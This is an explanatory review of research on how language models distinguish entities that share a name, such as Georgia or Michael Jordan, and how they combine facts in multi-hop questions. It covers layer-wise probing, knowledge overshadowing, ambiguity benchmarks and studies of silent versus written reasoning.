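Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied shared names in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They took about 160,000 sentences with labelled entities and recorded the model's vector at the last token of each name. If a model distinguishes the country of Georgia from the US state, the vectors for the country should form one cluster and those for the state another. The researchers measured this with an F1 score between 0 and 1, which combines the share of a cluster that belongs to a single entity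 with the share of an entity's mentions that fall within its cluster.

To measure how ambiguous a name is, they used its entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity i. If half the uses of "Oxford" meant the city and half the university, H would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If 95 percent meant the city, H would be only 0.20, because a reader who always assumed the city would rarely be wrong.

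In Llama 2 7B, the separation score for ambiguous names, averaged over levels of ambiguity, rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. The representations of the two Georgias overlapped at the input and were clearly separate by layer 8. Across five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B, the best layers scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Linear probes trained to identify the entity reached an F1 of about 0.9. Separation and probe performance both peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers.

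If a model resolves a shared name this early, most of its layers are still available for the second hop, as the identify-then-use view requires. But the method made the task easier in two ways. The researchers compressed each vector to 20 numbers, because even random vectors look well separated in thousands of dimensions, and they used linear discriminant analysis, which relies on the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. The scores therefore show that the information is present, but not that it is prominent in the full vector.

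They also gave the model each sentence twice and recorded the vector at the name in the second copy, because a left-to-right model can't use clues that come after the name on the first pass. In an ordinary question, the name appears once, and the clue may follow it. When a model reads "Which university employs the Michael Jordan who studies machine learning?", it has seen "university" by the time it reaches the name, but not "machine learning". It has to finish identifying him at a later word, and the study doesn't show which layers would do this.

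Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use these vectors. They copied the vector for a name such as "San Diego" into the place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", with San Diego and San Francisco as the options. With vectors from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Entities with better-separated vectors gave slightly better results, but separation accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation (a correlation of 0.18). The two cities in this example have different names, so this test is easier than distinguishing two entities that are both named Georgia.

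### What ambiguous words can and can't tell us

For ordinary words with two meanings, the greatest separation comes later. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra gave GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of sentences that use a word such as "bank" or "mouse" in different senses. In each layer, they measured the distance between the word's two vectors by their angle. They also swapped the vectors between the sentences and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The table gives the results for Qwen, with the swaps limited to words whose meanings are unrelated.

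| Layers of Qwen2.5-32B | Median distance between the two uses | Next words matching after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| early (0–14) | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| middle (15–48) | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| late (49–63) | 0.42 | 95% |

The distance was also greatest in the middle layers of the other two models. In all three, the predictions for the two sentences differed most in the last layers, where the vectors had moved closer together again. Late swaps have a strong effect partly because few layers remain that could change the copied vector. Still, the result suggests that a model may make different predictions for two Michael Jordans even when their vectors look similar in the last layers.

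Some of the measured distance may be unrelated to meaning. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so at that point the model has no information yet that the sentence is about a river. Another pair contrasts going "to the bank for money" with going "to the bank for fishing". The text is identical up to "bank", so the model's state there must be identical too, and a swap at that word would change nothing. The large effects must come from other pairs or from a different position. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed, so the study can't measure how often models fail to separate two meanings.

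The finding about middle layers may not apply to names. The meanings of a word often differ in grammar as well as in subject. For example, "bear" can be a noun or a verb, and different words tend to follow each. The name "Michael Jordan" has the same grammar whichever person it refers to. To tell two people with that name apart, a model needs stored facts about each, and it may have very few about the less famous one. The difference between "a fifth of the way" and "the middle layers" is also partly due to method. Sakata and colleagues searched for directions that separate entities, whereas Scott and colleagues compared whole vectors, in which a small but important difference can be hard to detect.

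### When the better-known entity wins

Even when a question says which entity it means, a model may answer as though it didn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. The words "North Korea" seem to have outweighed "singer". Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing, and they measure it with pairs of questions that share most of their wording. A is the fact that appears more often in the training data, and B is the rarer one. Their relative hallucination rate is

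R = p(answer A | question B) / p(answer A | question A)

Suppose a model answers "North Carolina" 90 percent of the time when asked about the university of Michael Jordan the basketball player, and 45 percent of the time when asked about the university of Michael Jordan the researcher, who teaches at Berkeley. Then R is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial facts made of random tokens, with the common kind of fact between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the rare kind. R grew with the logarithm of this ratio, P:

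R = α log(P / P_c)

α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. A rise in P from 2 to 4 therefore adds as much to R as a rise from 50 to 100. R also grew with the logarithm of the question's length relative to its distinguishing part, and with the logarithm of the model's size. When the researchers used these formulas to predict how often models would make such errors after fine-tuning on more natural text, their predictions were off by an average of 8 percent of the true rate.

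The formula can hold only over a limited range, because the values it predicts have no upper limit, while R should rarely exceed 1. Larger models showed more overshadowing when trained on the same small dataset, but developers usually train larger models on more text, which may help them learn the rarer facts. Zhang and colleagues did not test entities with the same name. Their definition fits such cases well, since the name is the shared wording and a word such as "researcher" distinguishes the entities, but nobody seems to have checked whether the formula applies.

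If the question gives only the name, an answer about the better-known person is a reasonable guess. That answer is an error if the model ignored information that should have changed it. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tests for this by removing a detail from the prompt and comparing the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions hardly change, the model was ignoring the detail.

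Zhang and colleagues use the same comparison to correct errors. For each likely answer, they take its log probability with the detail and subtract its log probability without the detail. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could work for the researcher.

| Candidate | With "the researcher" | Without it | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 50% | 70% | −0.34 |
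| Berkeley | 20% | 4% | 1.61 |

North Carolina is the more likely answer in both cases, but the detail raises only Berkeley's probability, so the method selects Berkeley. On a test set of overshadowed facts, the full method raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6 to 49.5 percent and that of Llama 2 7B from 20.8 to 46.8 percent, without further training. So in many of these errors, the model had the correct answer among its likely candidates but ranked it too low, as the late-selection view would predict. However, the method uses only the model's output, so it can't show whether the model represented both entities in earlier layers.

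### Merging two people into one

A model can also combine facts about several namesakes in one answer. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested this on models that are now old, using 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's lists of entities with the same name. The models received documents about the different entities, so they didn't have to recall anything. One question asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B described them as one man, writing that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

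Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five types. The table gives the range across five models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2), then the figures for GPT-4 alone.

| Type of answer | What the model wrote | All five models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | every valid answer, each with the entity's full name | 7–39% | 39% | 59% |
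| partial | some valid answers, each with the full name | 25–47% | 25% | 24% |
| ambiguous | one valid answer, without saying whose it is | 4–23% | 12% | 3% |
| merged | several answers, not all matched to a full name | 19–23% | 21% | 13% |
| none | no valid answer | 2–8% | 3% | 1% |

The share of merged answers was very similar across models that differed widely in how often they gave complete answers. But a merged answer doesn't always mean that the model confused different people. "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" gets the same label, although the model may have distinguished the three judges without saying so. GPT-4 improved after two worked examples, which suggests that it could often separate the entities once it had been shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

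### Wrong answers and missing answers

Each of Ji and colleagues' 3,600 questions needs at least two steps, and the models had to find the facts with a Wikipedia search tool. Half of the questions contain a shared name, and these questions have an average of 3.3 possible readings and about ten valid answers in total. The best model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025.

| Questions | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
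|---|---|---|---|
| with a shared name | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| without one | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid answers that it gives. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's list is complete and contains no invalid answers. GPT-5 rarely gave an invalid answer, even when a name was ambiguous, but it missed about half of the valid ones. The score of 0.13 therefore mostly reflects incomplete lists.

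GPT-5 could still often choose a different *Heat* from the one a user had in mind, because an answer counts as valid if it is right for any entity with that name. Suppose a question has three readings, each with the same number of answers. A model that considered only the most famous entity, and answered perfectly about it, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an exact match of 0. GPT-5's recall of 0.48 suggests that it often covers more than one reading.

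The shared name may not account for the whole difference between the two rows, because the questions differ in other ways. Questions with a shared name have slightly longer answer lists but need fewer steps on average (3.7 versus 4.3). Errors in the reference lists could also lower the scores, since human reviewers rated only about 91 percent of the sampled entries as correct.

Many of GPT-5's failures began with its search. In 71 percent of them, the documents it retrieved didn't contain all the valid answers. It left out an answer that the documents contained in only 12 percent. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to expand the question and consider different readings before searching, its recall on shared names rose by 0.13. So it could identify some of the other entities but hadn't looked for them. Exact match hardly improved, because a question counts as failed if even one answer is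 missing.

Park and colleagues tested ambiguity more broadly. *MARCH* contains 2,209 questions, divided almost equally into three types:

- Semantic: a word or name has several meanings, as with "Mustang".
- Syntactic: the sentence has more than one structure. If a detective saw a suspect with a telescope, either of them could have had it.
- Constraint: a condition is too specific or open to dispute. Sources disagree on whether Europe's highest mountain is Elbrus or Mont Blanc, so a question about the capital of its country has more than one answer.

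Only the semantic type includes shared names. Each question has two reference answers, one for each reading, and the main score is the share of those answers that appear in the model's response. Without any documents, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 scored between 16 and 21 percent. When they could use retrieved documents and write out their steps, they scored 21 to 26 percent. A system that first lists the possible readings and then searches for each one scored 29 to 39 percent. Two people with web access scored 73 percent on a sample of 60 questions. The scores by type, which appear to come from the system that lists readings, were 25 to 34 percent for semantic questions and 33 to 46 percent for constraint questions.

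Park and colleagues attribute the low scores to models settling on one reading early, searching only for that one, and never encountering the other. This probably happens often, but a model that always chose one reading and answered it correctly would still score 50 percent. Scores below 26 percent mean that the models often missed the reference answer even for the reading they chose. The scoring method may be part of the reason, since a response must contain the reference answer almost word for word, and a quarter of these answers are at least 15 tokens long. Similar methods scored 72 to 82 percent on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that don't need several hops. The extra hop therefore seems to make the task much harder, although the questions and answers also differ in other ways. All the models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

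Low scores like these can't show whether a model ever represented the second entity. It might have represented both Mustangs and then dropped the guitar, or never recalled the guitar at all. No published study appears to have traced a two-hop question about a shared name through a model's layers. Doing so would require some adapting of the usual decoding methods. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models can generate an entity's name from its internal representation, but both Michael Jordans would produce the same name. A researcher would instead have to decode something that differs between the two men, such as their profession, and then change its representation to see whether the answer switches from one man's university to the other's.

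## What changes when the question says which entity is meant

Researchers can also study how a model chooses an entity by making the choice easier and measuring how much its answers improve. They can add a hint that settles which entity an ambiguous name refers to. "Superstition", for example, is also the title of an album by Siouxsie and the Banshees, so a question about its singer has two readings. Researchers can also replace a description with the entity's name, or let the model write the name before it answers.

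| Change | What the model reads or writes | What it must still do silently |
|---|---|---|
| none | "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" | choose song or album, find the singer, find the mother |
| hint | "The mother of the singer of the song 'Superstition' is" | find the singer, find the mother |
| name | "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" | find the mother |
| writing | the model writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", then answers | find one person at a time |

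Only the hint leaves both hops in the forward pass that produces the answer. Naming Stevie Wonder in the question removes the first hop, and having the model write his name before it answers moves that hop to an earlier forward pass. If accuracy rises after either of these two changes, the model may have been choosing the wrong singer before, or it may have chosen the right one and failed to use that result in the second hop.

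Naming the entity in the question can raise accuracy even if a model never fails to combine two facts it knows. Suppose a model knows the singers of 90 percent of songs and the mothers of 80 percent of singers, and the two are independent. When asked who a singer's mother is, it will answer correctly 72 percent of the time if the question describes the singer by a song (0.9 × 0.8) and 80 percent of the time if it names the singer. The extra 8 points all come from songs whose singer the model didn't know.

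### Hints about an ambiguous name

*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested hints on six models, now old, using 49 names that can each mean a company or something else, such as an animal (Jaguar), a fruit (Apple), a person (Disney) or a place (Patagonia). The researchers first asked each model about both meanings and kept only the names for which every model could describe both. Any later mistake about the meaning was therefore a failure to apply knowledge the model had.

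To find each model's preferred reading, the researchers gave it a list of names from one category and asked it to group them by what they had in common. They then asked for a property that fits only one reading, such as the founding year of Apple. In the version with a hint, they asked for the founding year of "company Apple". They scored only whether the model answered about the right kind of entity, not whether the year was correct.

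| Model | Preferred reading, no hint | Preferred, hint | Other reading, no hint | Other, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87.8% | 95.9% | 63.3% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 100% | 63.3% | 87.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6% | 100% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 100% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 100% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 98.0% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Average | 85.4% | 99.0% | 74.5% | 85.1% |

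The hint removed more than 90 percent of the errors on preferred readings but only about 40 percent of those on the other readings, where the models needed it more. The differences between individual models are less reliable, because a single name changes a score by 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5's improvement on the other readings, for instance, comes from one name.

Even without a hint, the question made clear which entity it meant, since a fruit has no founding year. The hint only repeated that clue, so the improvement suggests that the models had given the clue too little weight. Sometimes they gave the hint too little weight as well. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it replied that Boeing is a corporation. This looks like the knowledge overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues described, although the odd wording may have contributed, since someone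 who wanted William Boeing's date of birth would normally give his full name.

Sedova and colleagues attribute the preferences to popularity, which they estimated from Wikipedia page views. No model interpreted "Boeing" as a person without a hint, and the company's page has nearly 1.5 times as many views as the founder's. Tesla and Disney are more popular as people, and the models tended to interpret those names as people. However, page views are a rough guide because they measure interest in an entity, not how often writers use the name alone to refer to it. "Boeing" alone probably means the company in far more than the roughly 60 percent of cases that the page views would suggest.

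Asking a model which entity its answer referred to is an unreliable way to check its choice. Sedova and colleagues took facts from models' answers and asked the same models to confirm them. Llama 3 was the most consistent, confirming all the facts from its own answers for more than 80 percent of names. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that as his date of birth.

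In a multi-hop question, a hint can also lead a model to the right answer without helping it identify the entity. Telling a model that Michael Jordan studies machine learning might make "Berkeley" more likely just because the university is associated with the field. A researcher could test for this by attaching the same hint to an invented name. If the model answers "Berkeley" as often, the hint is acting as a shortcut.

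### Replacing a description with a name

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that name an entity with prompts that describe it, using two small, old models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. They wrote 106 pairs of prompts by hand, such as "George Washington fought in the" and "The first president of the United States fought in the". They also generated 1,000 pairs from a dataset of linked facts, many about obscure people such as the director of the film *Lilli's Marriage*.

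On the handwritten prompts, naming the entity nearly doubled the average probability of the right answer, from 8.7 to 15.7 percent in the small model and from 15.7 to 28.0 percent in the large one. It made almost no difference on the generated prompts, where both models gave the right answer a probability of about 0.2 percent or less either way. Naming the entity doesn't help if the model hasn't learned the fact the question asks for, such as a director's nationality.

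The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads at the last word to see where the two kinds of prompt diverged. When a prompt named Barack Obama and asked what he was a member of, one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small promoted words such as "Obama", "Congressional" and "Washington". When the prompts only described an entity, the researchers found that heads retrieved wrong, insufficient or irrelevant information. The researchers concluded that the models often failed to recall the entity, so they tried adding it to the computation themselves.

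Their method runs the logit lens in reverse. It takes the tokens of the missing name, adds up their vectors from the unembedding matrix W, and adds the result to the output of the attention heads in one layer:

new attention output = old attention output + τ · (B Wᵀ)

B marks the tokens of the name, and τ sets the strength of the injection. The researchers tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15. The table shows the best combination of layer and strength for each model and set of prompts, and the average change in the probability of the right answer. As a control, they injected common words, such as nouns and verbs, at the same layer and strength.

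| Model and prompts | Best layer | Missing name | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, handwritten | 7 of 12 | +45% | −8% to −6% |
| Large, handwritten | 14 of 36 | +68% | −10% to −4% |
| Small, generated | 6 of 12 | +424% | −17% to +2% |
| Large, generated | 8 of 36 | +204% | +4% to +18% |

These are relative changes, and the largest, 424 percent, raised the probability only from 0.09 percent to less than half a percent. The 45 percent rise, from 8.7 to 12.6 percent, is useful but still leaves the probability below the 15.7 percent that GPT-2 Small reached when the prompt named the entity. The effect also varied greatly between prompts. At one fixed setting in GPT-2 Small, injecting "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4 to 22.6 percent, while injecting "Bill Gates" raised the probability of "Seattle" only from 1.6 to 2.4 percent.

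Choosing the best setting on the same prompts inflates the gains somewhat, though less than in back-patching, where Biran and colleagues could use a different pair of layers for every question. The control is a bigger weakness, because it shows that the injected words have to be relevant but not that the model treats them as the entity in the description. A better test would inject "Burj Khalifa" into the prompt about the city with the biggest church in the world and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Dubai.

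Shi's replacement experiments in larger models come close to this. They inserted representations that the model itself had produced when reading a name, which are probably closer to what later layers normally receive than a sum of output vectors is. Naming the entity still helps modern models when the facts are in the prompt, as it did for Qwen3-4B in the study of addressing heads.

### What current models can do silently

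*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often open models succeed without written reasoning. Detkov and colleagues switched off written reasoning in DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models and tested them on chains of one to six Wikidata facts. For questions answered from memory, they kept a chain only if the model could answer every single-hop question in it. On those chains, the models answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops.

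Among closed models, Gemini 3 Pro reached 60 percent accuracy on two-hop questions in Greenblatt's tests, and Subramani's small test suggests that GPT-6 Astra can handle longer descriptions. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the open models, because Greenblatt did not require the models to know each fact. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-adjacent entities, but such entities can still appear together in ordinary text, so models may have reached some of the correct answers through shortcuts.

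The results were different when Detkov and colleagues gave the models the facts. They replaced every entity with an invented name and mixed the chain with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly, and each answered at least 94 percent of three-hop questions correctly. Picking a chain at random would give the right answer about 6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. Kimi answered 81 percent of questions correctly at four hops, 58 percent at five and 29 percent at six.

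This result helps explain why most of Allen-Zhu's models could not beat guessing on two-hop questions about birth years. Random names can't be the whole reason, because the names in *ImplicitHop* are also invented. Models with full commercial training, most of them much larger, can evidently follow two written links without help from familiar names. The comparison doesn't show whether size, training data or post-training explains the difference.

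The models did best when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, so that they could use both the text and their memory. At six hops they answered 36 to 71 percent of questions correctly, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the text alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. If text and memory were independent routes to the answer, combining them would give at most about 33 percent (1 − 0.71 × 0.94), so the two sources must help each other. A model might take one link from the text and the next from memory. Real names also make shortcuts possible, since a model could pick the final entity it associates most strongly with the first.

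Even for two hops, having the connections in the text is not always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a list of connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points and asked for any point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models from the Wikidata test named a direct neighbour almost perfectly, but they found a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time and a point three steps away 12 to 24 percent of the time. We can estimate from the settings of the random networks that a blind guess would succeed about 14 percent of the time for two steps and 25 percent for three.

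Scores were perfect on two-hop chains, where the question determines a single bridge ("the director of" some film). In the network, a point has three neighbours on average and any of them could be the bridge, but some of the points they lead to may also be direct neighbours of the start and therefore wrong. The model has to choose one candidate without guidance or keep track of several, and then exclude the wrong results. The two-letter labels and the lack of named relations could also matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number of candidates as the cause of the difference in scores.

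### The compositionality gap

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall separately, and called this the compositionality gap. A question counts towards the gap when the model gets both single facts, r1(e1) and r2(e2), right but their combination, r2(r1(e1)), wrong.

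The size of the gap depends on the denominator. Suppose a model gets both facts right for 60 of 100 questions but fails to combine them for 24 of those 60. The gap is 24 percent of all questions, but 40 percent of the questions for which the model gets both facts right. The second figure is better for comparing models, since the first can shrink just because a model gets fewer facts right.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirmed the gap in newer Llama, OLMo, DeepSeek and GPT models. It also found the gap in tasks with no bridge entity in the usual sense, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from using one step's result as the input to the next, whether or not that result is an entity the model has to identify.

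### Facts that no model could have met before

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to rule out remembered answers by teaching models invented facts about who people married and where their spouses were born. A model might learn, in separate documents, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

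The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and in written steps, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data and tested them on the 243 unseen questions.

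All four models recalled the individual facts and answered well when they wrote out the spouse's name. Without writing it out, they scored no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question, so they had not made even partial progress towards the answer.

The researchers then tried two ways of fixing this in Llama 3 8B:

- They trained layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, so that the model would meet them in the right order. Accuracy stayed near chance.
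- They rewarded the model for representing the spouse at the end of the description in layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its answers did not improve.

The first fix failed, which counts against the idea that the model simply identifies the bridge too late. The researchers add that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts a question needs would be in the right order by chance about half the time, so lateness alone should have left accuracy near 50 percent. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because facts tend to cluster in neighbouring layers, and the model would often have passed the second fact by the time it identified the bridge. The second fix is less informative. The model never learned to represent the spouse on the test questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good representation would have been enough.

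### When silent answering worked

The same study found conditions in which models could combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Llama 3 8B did better when both facts always appeared in the same training document, and also when the prompt contained them among ten pairs of facts about other people.

When a model answers two-hop questions correctly after training on documents that contain both facts, that is only weak evidence that it reasons in two hops. If Russ and the city Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn a direct link between them, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if each document mentions several people, a model that has learned only which names and cities occur together would do better than guessing among all the cities in the dataset. The right baseline is therefore a guess among the cities in that document.

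The better evidence comes from mixing invented and real facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about the creator of that person's favourite language. The model had already learned who created Scala in its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, the models recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. They answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. If they had combined the facts perfectly, they would have answered about 65 percent, so they achieved a little under a third of what was possible. No earlier text could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so the models must have used Scala to reach the answer.

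The researchers were puzzled that models could handle one invented fact but not two. A later paper, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggests an explanation. Success in its small models depended on whether the second fact had appeared in training as a second hop. The birthplaces of invented spouses had appeared only as single facts, whereas a large body of ordinary text probably contains many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then mention its creator. If this explanation is right, the invented fact did not prevent success because it was the first hop. Pairing a real first fact with an invented second one would test this, and silent accuracy should fall to chance.

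It may also explain why training facts into the right layers didn't help. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes that a model learns to represent Hay in one form when it outputs her name and in another when it reads her name to look something up. The upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that contained the word "Hay", so they may not have been able to retrieve it from the form that the lower layers produced. Writing "Hay" in the question removes this mismatch. In the small models, training the upper layers directly on internal vectors did help.

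### What writing adds besides the name

Writing out reasoning before answering can help a model even when there is no bridge entity to name. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested three models whose written reasoning users can switch on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). The factual questions mostly had only one hop, so there was usually no bridge entity to write, but reasoning helped all three models. In one test set, the questions that needed several steps or some reasoning, about 10 percent of the total, didn't benefit more than the simple ones, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

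Some of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was equally long. Accuracy with this filler was 26.2 percent on one set and 55.4 percent on the other, compared with 20.6 and 45.7 percent without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On one of the sets, accuracy stopped rising at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. The count from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt added to questions probably worked similarly.

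Filler never did as well as real reasoning, because related facts also help. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts Gemini had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. So mentioning Motown or *Songs in the Key of Life* might make it easier for a model to recall the name of the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

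*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. It distinguishes this from deriving an answer from other facts, and from producing more varied answers so that one of many attempts happens to be right. Better recall, unlike lucky variation, should make a model right consistently. The distinction matters for Gekhman and colleagues' results because their main measure is the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts succeeds, which more varied answers could also raise. However, they found that reasoning raised the accuracy of single attempts too.

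Better recall can't explain much of the improvement on the invented facts about spouses and cities, since the models already recalled the single facts almost perfectly. It could explain more of the improvement on real questions. A model passes the usual test of knowing who Stevie Wonder's mother is if it names her once when asked directly, but it may still recall her name only weakly. Extra computation could contribute in both cases, and the invented-fact study didn't include filler as a control.

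These effects can be separated by choosing what comes before the answer and keeping its length the same.

| Text before the answer | What it gives the model |
|---|---|
| meaningless filler | more computation |
| true facts about Motown that don't name the singer | more computation and related facts |
| "The singer is Stevie Wonder" | all of this and the bridge entity |
| "The singer is Michael Jackson" | more computation and the wrong bridge entity |

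The second row should leave out anything that identifies Wonder indirectly, or it would also supply the bridge. The last row is the most useful because a model that uses the written name for the second hop should give Jackson's mother instead of Lula. Gekhman and colleagues found that final answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained a false fact, but hard questions could cause both errors. Deliberately writing in the wrong singer would avoid that problem because the question stays the same.
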